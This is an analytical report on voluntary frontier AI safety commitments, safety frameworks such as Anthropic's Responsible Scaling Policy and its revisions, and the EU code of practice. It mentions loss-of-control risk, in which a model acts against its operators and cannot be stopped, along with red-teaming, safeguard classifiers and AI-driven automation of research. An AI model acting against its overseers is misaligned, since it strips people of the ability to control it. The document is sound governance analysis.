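# Functions of voluntary frontier AI safety commitments and shared evaluation bodies

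## What voluntary commitments and evaluation bodies are, and four functions they can serve

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by developers of the most capable AI models to take precautions that no law required. Shared evaluation bodies are organisations or networks that test models from more than one developer, or set the terms for such testing. Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later. Companies made the best-known promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. During those two years, Britain, the United States and Japan each founded a government AI safety institute.

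A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same definition, adapted from the Seoul commitments. The boundary moves as the technology improves, and small differences in wording determine which models a commitment covers. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best existing models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies signed that September, the comparison changed to each company's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Under the July wording, a company some way behind the leaders could have signed without having any models that the commitments covered.

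The promises address a small group of severe risks. A model could help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or give someone without specialist training the knowledge to make a biological or chemical weapon. There is also a risk of loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The White House commitments included a promise of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, in areas including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and the control of autonomous systems.

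"Voluntary" means there is no legal duty, but companies may still sign under pressure. The American promises followed several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. A developer has no authority over anyone else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, leaves out voluntary industry commitments because the issuer "holds no governance mandate". A signatory that does less than it promised also faces no legal penalty under the promise itself.

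### Institutions and organisations

Oran Young, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent several decades studying how countries manage shared environmental problems without a world government. Much of that work uses a distinction between institutions and organisations. Writing for E-International Relations in 2012, Young defined an institution as a set of rights, rules and decision-making procedures that gives rise to social practices, assigns roles to participants and regulates their dealings. An organisation is a material entity with offices, staff, a budget and legal personality. Young uses "regime" for an institution specialised to one issue or area, such as the ozone layer or Antarctica.

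Many institutions have their own organisation, as the world trade regime has the World Trade Organization. Others depend on a separate one, as the ozone regime does on the UN Environment Programme for much of its administrative work. Some have none, and the White House commitments come close to this. Sixteen companies eventually signed up to eight commitments, but nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public. By Young's definition, even the institution was minimal, because the signatories had rules but no agreed way to decide whether anyone had broken them. The commitments formally outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, but this is weak evidence that they had any effect, because keeping such a pledge in place takes almost no effort.

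An evaluation institute, by contrast, may employ engineers and own computers but have no power to make a developer hand over a model. It must then negotiate the terms of access or rely on terms set elsewhere. Young (2012), in *Sugaring off*, a retrospective of the environmental research, treats it as an open question whether organisations can operate independently of regimes, or even take the lead in creating new ones.

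### The four functions

Young's book *Governance in World Affairs* (1999) classifies regimes by the tasks they carry out, according to Monica Tennberg's review in *The Northern Review*. *Sugaring off* briefly restates the division. Young writes that regimes often have procedural, programmatic and generative functions as well as the regulatory one people tend to think of. The table adapts these four functions to AI, alongside Young's environmental examples.

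| Function | Definition for AI arrangements | Environmental example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting (Young's "regulatory") | Telling developers what they must or must not do | The ban on mining in Antarctica |
| Procedural | Establishing a regular way to report, review, decide or settle disputes | Setting annual catch quotas in a fishery |
| Programme ("programmatic") | Pooling people, money or access to carry out joint work, such as testing | Cleaning up the Rhine |
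| Standard-generating ("generative") | Producing shared measures, terms and practices that others can adopt | The assessment programme of Europe's regime for air pollution that crosses borders |

Young uses "generative" to cover adding to knowledge about a problem, judging how severe it is, and framing it so that it reaches policy agendas. Tennberg's account of Arctic cooperation goes further and includes the emergence of the Arctic as a political space. The standard-generating function in the table is narrower than Young's category but wider than technical standards. It includes common tests, shared terms and new practices, such as publishing a safety report with each model, provided that others can adopt them. A finding about the abilities of one model is a product of the testing programme and does not count by itself.

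Standards can spread even when no one has authority over those who adopt them. *The Interplay of International Regimes* (Stokke, 2001) traces the spread of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. The principle gained global recognition in the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, reappeared in the 1992 Rio Declaration and then entered fisheries management. States that had accepted it for ozone had no duty to apply it to fish, but they copied it because it offered a ready solution. Stokke also notes that a solution from another field may fit badly and crowd out a better one.

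The other functions depend less on legal force than rule-setting does, at least on the Arctic evidence. Stokke (2007), in *A legal regime for the Arctic?*, argues that the region's non-binding bodies had already improved knowledge, practical guidance and states' capacity to meet existing commitments, and that a binding treaty would add little. Young, in *The Way Forward for the Arctic Council*, likewise attributes the council's success to its generative role, despite its limited organisational capacity. The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI developers are racing to sell rival products and Arctic governments are not. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. This competition could also make companies reluctant to share incident data or open their models to joint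 tests.

### A test for telling the functions apart

Asking what would stop happening if a given clause or body disappeared usually separates the functions. This question comes from research on whether regimes work. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) describes the "no-regime counterfactual", the probable course of events had the regime never existed. Researchers compare it with actual events to estimate how much a regime achieves.

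Suppose that five developers sign an agreement with four clauses:

- No signatory will release a model that its own tests place above risk level 3.
- The signatories' heads of safety will meet every quarter to review incidents and to decide whether the risk levels need changing.
- Each signatory will pay a fifth of the cost of testing every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon.
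- A serious incident is an event in which a model's output or action contributes to a death, or to damage above $10 million.

Without the release ban, a developer could release a level 4 model without breaking its commitment, so the ban has a rule-setting function. Without the quarterly meeting, the ban would still apply, but the companies would lose their regular way of reviewing incidents and revising the levels, so the meeting has a procedural function. Without the cost-sharing clause, the pooled funding would end, and the tests would stop unless one company chose to pay for them alone, so the clause has a programme function.

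The definition of a serious incident has a standard-generating function. Deleting it has the least visible effect, because every duty in the agreement remains. But the five companies might then count incidents differently, so nobody could compare their figures, and legislators would have no wording to borrow.

Any clause with "will" in it imposes a duty, even if only to attend a meeting. If that were enough, almost every commitment would count as rule-setting, so the test depends on the main loss from removing a clause. Removing the quarterly meeting would chiefly mean losing the review, since the duty to attend was only a means to it. Clauses can also depend on one another. If the agreement also required a report of every serious incident within three days, the definition would determine which incidents had to be reported as well as supply a common term. It is therefore better to apply the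 test to each clause separately and then to the agreement as a whole. Young expects such mixtures, since the functions are "not mutually exclusive" and one or another may matter more at different stages of a regime.

### A promise to publish one's own rules

One common type of AI commitment is harder to classify. A developer promises to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky with formalising this structure as "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025.

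The promise sets a rule only about publication: a company that publishes its framework just because it promised to would stop if the promise were withdrawn. The signatory still chooses its own thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses them, so even a framework with hardly any limits would satisfy the promise.

Rules about conduct appear only in the framework, which the developer writes and can change. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, in which one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. A promise only to publish a framework would have been kept both before and after the change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts this kind of unilateral revision as a failure of accountability, and notes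 that the laboratories also choose the scope of their own policies.

There is still a case for leaving the content open. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with high-level principles, arguing that detailed rules quickly become outdated and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices while the field is young. But they add the condition that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. A promise to publish gives developers the same discretion without providing that oversight.

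The promise may also have a standard-generating function. Once several frameworks are public, developers can copy thresholds from one another, and Karnofsky argued that voluntary adoption could produce prototypes for later regulation. Publication alone does not show that this has happened. Better evidence would be a second company using the same threshold, or a statute with the same structure. Based on its text alone, the promise is most safely classified as having a rule-setting function limited to disclosure, and possibly a standard-generating function. Whether a particular framework also sets rules for the developer's conduct depends on its clauses.

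### Stated and performed functions

The test can give different results when applied to a document and when applied to events. A stated function is one the document assigns to the arrangement, while a performed function is one the arrangement carries out in practice, so that something would be different without it.

Young's work on effectiveness uses a similar sequence. Outputs are the regulations and infrastructure that put a regime into practice, outcomes are changes in behaviour, and impacts are progress on the problem. Each can occur without the next. In a collection of 37 environmental cases that Young cites, half of the regimes changed behaviour and 35% played a significant role in solving the problem. For a release ban, evidence of performance might be a launch that a developer delayed or cancelled, and for a shared definition it would be use by people who did not write it.

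Such evidence can be hard to obtain, as the White House commitments show. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public documentation from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for the security of model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it.

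But a zero means only that the search didn't find enough public documentation. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. A zero therefore doesn't show that the weights were unguarded, though it also provides no evidence that the promise had an effect. A high score doesn't prove that the promise had an effect either, since a company can earn one for work it would have done anyway.

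An arrangement can also perform a function that few people expected of it. The Arctic environmental regime's joint programmes produced much of the knowledge described above, although Tennberg reports that observers had often dismissed the regime because it neither regulated nor set procedures. Other effects fall outside the four functions. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

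To measure how well a regime performs, Young gives a formula:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

E is effectiveness, AP is actual performance, NR is the no-regime counterfactual and CO is the collective optimum, an ideal outcome for the group. Suppose ten developers promise to test their models for cyberattack capabilities before release, and seven do. If four would have tested without the promise, effectiveness is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 0.5. If all seven would have tested anyway, effectiveness is zero, although the public record is the same in both cases.

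Young describes this measure as attractive in concept but hard to apply. For AI commitments, the main difficulty is that nobody can observe NR directly. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did under each commitment and whether it changed how they acted.

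## The White House and Seoul commitments of 2023 and 2024

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised a list of actions, such as testing their models and guarding the weights. In May 2024, ten months after the first companies signed those commitments, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write and publish their own safety rules, and to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep within those rules. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. Outsiders can compare all the White House signatories with a single list, but they have to judge each Seoul signatory mostly by a document it wrote about itself.

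### Two designs

In the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promised to red-team every major release of a new model within scope, using both their own staff and independent experts. The tests were to cover weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and social harms such as discrimination. Companies also promised to restrict unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require access, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. Other clauses cover rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images with watermarks or similar labels, and publishing a report on each significant new model. The promises on research and on "society's greatest challenges" are much looser. Companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, for instance, and to supporting work on problems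 such as climate change.

The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No clause named a test result that would stop a release. Within weeks, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that companies had agreed to red-team their models without agreeing how the results would affect the decision to deploy. A company could find that its model gave real help with a pathogen, disclose the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to red-team.

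In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it, explain how the company will stay below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

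This is a rule about conduct, so it goes further than the promise to publish discussed in the previous section. But the company chooses the threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and also judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Companies may change their approach if they explain the change in public. Outsiders have no guaranteed role, since a signatory need only explain how it involves them, "if at all".

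The table sorts the main clauses by asking what would stop if each one disappeared.

| Function | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | Red-team new models; restrict access to unreleased weights; label AI-generated sound and images | Publish a safety framework; set thresholds for intolerable risk; do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep risk below them |
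| Procedural | Report on each significant new model; reward outsiders who report flaws; join a forum for sharing information | Explain changes of approach in public; assign responsibility inside the company; share further detail with governments |
| Programme | None | None |
| Standard-generating | Develop shared practices through the forum, and a common technical framework for labelling | Define frontier AI; contribute to best practice and international standards |

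The programme row is empty because each company tests its own models at its own expense. Neither document created a joint budget or gave anyone a right of access to another company's model. The White House forum clause comes closest to a joint programme because its text mentions technical working groups, but a company could keep the promise just by joining a group. All sixteen companies did so through a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not establish that members used the consortium to share information about risks. They found evidence of such sharing for only seven companies, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, a separate industry association.

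The White House list did serve to some extent as a standard for later commitments. The Seoul signatories affirmed a set of "current best practices" that repeats all eight White House commitments, often in nearly the same words. Seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had never signed the White House document: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Mistral in France, Zhipu in China and xAI in the United States. This is evidence that the wording of a list negotiated in Washington spread to companies in five countries within a year, but not that those companies adopted the practices it describes.

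### Scores on the White House commitments

The best evidence on what the White House signatories did is the scoring study cited in the previous section, which found an average score of 53%. Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the commitments and wrote criteria for each. For example, to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers counted only what companies had published themselves and ignored leaks and news reports.

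OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%), but it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off.

The commitment to secure model weights had the lowest average score, which the study reports as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure must be right, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on all three indicators and the other five earned at most two points each, so the average could not exceed 20.8% (10 of 48 points). The commitment to reward outside reports of flaws had the next lowest average, 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and only they documented red-teaming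 across all the listed risks.

As the previous section explained, a zero for the security of weights may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. But the eight zeros for outside reporting probably do reflect missing or inadequate reward schemes, because such schemes are useless unless outside researchers know about them. A journalist's survey for MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues discuss, supports this interpretation. Six of the seven original signatories answered questions about their conduct, and the survey found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or outside reporting.

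Some of the high scores are misleading too. Labelling AI-generated content has the highest average, 92.2%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so met most of this commitment by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. The total score also emphasizes documentation, since seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern model weights.

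Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else, and the July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that joined that September. These two gaps largely reflect the same companies' scores, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%. The commitments also suit large model developers better than companies such as Salesforce or Palantir, whose main business is something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. If so, much of the gap would have existed without the commitments, but the study has no scores from before July 2023 to test this.

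### From a capability threshold to a safeguard

The Seoul commitments have no common list to score. Their substance is in the companies' frameworks, and help with biological weapons illustrates how they work. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A later version, in force in May 2025, set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes this wording in a comparison of the frameworks by METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that introduced the idea of them in 2023.

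The next step is to test whether a model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. In May 2025, evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic responded by activating stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

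The most important of these are classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also lets some trusted users bypass the classifiers, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and guards the model's weights more tightly, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

Testing whether a model has crossed a risk threshold proved difficult. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its biological threshold. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

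Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty. It could afford to because a classifier adds some cost but lets the company keep selling the model. If the required response had been to stop training, the same uncertainty would have given the company a reason to conclude that it hadn't crossed the line.

Other developers' biological thresholds are similar but not interchangeable. OpenAI's "High" level requires a model to give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, while Google DeepMind measures the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's "High" level can apply when a model helps either a moderately skilled person make a known weapon or an expert develop a new one. A model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies ran the same experiments.

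The previous section suggested that a second company with the same threshold, or a statute with the same structure, would be evidence that published frameworks generate standards. The structure has spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and laws in California and elsewhere now require large developers to publish one. The thresholds have spread much less, and regulators still have no common measure for comparing two companies' results.

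### Who published a framework

In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It identified nine common elements and recorded which frameworks contain each.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
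| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 | None |
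| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Every company has a way to change its framework, but a third of them have no conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting either development or deployment, although Cohere made the promise as an original Seoul signatory. A missing capability threshold is less clearly a failure, because the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk. The table also records only whether a passage exists, so a framework can be counted in the first row even if its threshold is so high that no model will reach it for years.

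Testing that draws out a model's full abilities is the rarest element, and it affects the value of most of the others. Developers can underestimate a model's abilities by prompting it poorly or by testing a version that refuses dangerous requests. The model then appears to be below the threshold, so the safeguards required above it don't apply.

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, making twenty signatories. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six of the twenty as having no framework: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. NVIDIA, which joined after the summit, published its framework late.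 METR still listed it as having none in March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline.

Of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, ten had published a framework of the kind they promised, two had published something narrower and four had published nothing. Publishing a framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check and probably the easiest to keep. The four companies that published nothing faced no penalty, and nobody was responsible for asking them why.

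METR's count is a year old, and some of the documents it was based on have changed. In November 2026, METR's index, *Published company policies*, listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. The count's row on halting development includes Anthropic based on version 2.2, which the company has since replaced.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

A company can repeal a safety rule it wrote for itself. Anthropic is the best case for examining how binding such rules are, because its original promise was among the strictest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy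 models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

By then, Anthropic had dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Claude Opus 4 triggered ASL-3 in May 2025, Obsolete reported that the definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy didn't include in the promised detail. Anthropic's main list of policy changes did not mention the removal, which appeared only in a marked-up copy linked from the page.

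The revision of February 2026 was much larger, and Anthropic announced it openly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to carry out the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It retains a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. The policy requires no delay if some rivals are close behind and careless, the situation that many people worry about most.

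Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem mentioned in the previous section. It argued that the least careful developers would set the pace, and that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

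Anthropic gave two further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous test results weakened the public case for action. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

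Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers took this view, and that some had concluded that safety commitments from AI laboratories were now worthless. They asked why anyone else would make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In a second post, Mowshowitz added that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

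*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, answers that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. The essay also concedes that it had been easy to think the policy bound the company more firmly than it did.

Both sides have a point. The text allowed Anthropic to change the policy, so the revision was not a formal breach. But the promise was valuable to outsiders only to the extent that they expected the company to keep it once doing so hurt its interests. Anthropic withdrew the promise before that happened. In the new policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen", though it thought this likely enough to prepare for.

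Anthropic says its earlier policy pushed staff to develop better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that the burden was reasonable. Outsiders cannot check whether the company would have built them anyway, since it also had commercial and reputational reasons to stop its product from helping terrorists. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, the rule worked when compliance was manageable, and the company removed it before it could require a long pause.

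Version 3.0 has weaker rules on conduct but stronger procedures. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although the goals are "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

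It is unclear whether the revision is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic committed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. It now says that it cannot promise to meet its own recommended standard without knowing what others will do. But the Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to evolve if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published them at length. This permission covers all eight paragraphs of the commitments, including the one with the promise to stop. If that reading is correct, a signatory can withdraw from the central promise by explaining why, and the commitments guarantee little more than that explanation.

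### The acceleration threshold in November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic reached one of the thresholds in the revised policy, so outsiders could see what effect a threshold had without the general promise to pause. This threshold concerns the automation of AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve too quickly for testing and safeguards to keep up.

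Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet it. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities. The normal rate is whichever is higher: the rate it would otherwise expect, or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
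- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research, and not from more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily meet this demanding standard, because twice the research effort does not always produce twice the progress.

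The test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Because version 3.4 uses the word "expects," the company can cross the threshold based on a forecast, before any existing model has produced the acceleration.

Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* dates the filing to 2 November. Three days later METR, which had examined internal data, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promising that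 the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

The company confirmed in a second amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it described the assessment as uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the statements are compatible, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

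The difference affects whether the policy requires an outside review. Review is compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which includes any model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. The November statement said that the company had crossed the threshold but did not name a model that had. Taken literally, the policy might not yet require a review, but given its purpose it should, because the threshold is meant to show when the company's research has become dangerous enough to need closer scrutiny.

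The rest of the planned response is mostly work that Anthropic had already committed to. It includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work that AI systems search for threats, systematic checks on Claude's behavior, and internal red-teaming that finds more weaknesses than the company's public bug bounty. None of this work requires a halt, and the promise to delay still applies only where competitors' position meets the policy's conditions, although version 3.4 adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

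On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and had barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports these measures and Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

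There is no good evidence that the threshold caused the six-week delay, in the sense that the delay would not have happened without it. The two announcements came only 20 days apart, but Amodei presented the measures as steps that Anthropic had taken on its own, and the policy did not require the postponement. The threshold may still have had a less direct effect, by making the company measure its own acceleration and put a conclusion on record for investors.

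The delay also complicates the argument for the February revision. Anthropic had said that it could not promise to pause while rivals pressed on, yet it postponed a training run when leading American developers were, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The six-week delay is consistent with Anthropic's position because it is much shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required, but it suggests that competition leaves more room for unilateral restraint than the February argument implied. Rather than rely on such restraint, Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

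## The EU code of practice and laws built on voluntary commitments

The Seoul signatories that published no safety framework broke a commitment that was not legally binding. In the European Union, the AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a separate document that companies can choose whether to sign, supplies the detail.

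### The safety and security chapter

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work on safety and security. They spent nine months on it and took comments from companies, civil society and other experts. The code was published on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models.

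The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

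A company that signs the code must write a safety framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before release, the company judges whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for errors in its tests, and it may develop, release or use the model only if they are.

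Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, and the company still sets its own tiers. But it must also show its reasoning to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) gives the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The company must also submit a report on each model by the time of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed, describe conditions under which the justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

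Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. After release, the company must give outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

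The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material.

### What a signature changes

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some are small companies for which the safety chapter is optional. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed at least part of the code, but none of the three Chinese signatories has. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office the kind of framework under the code that it failed to publish after Seoul.

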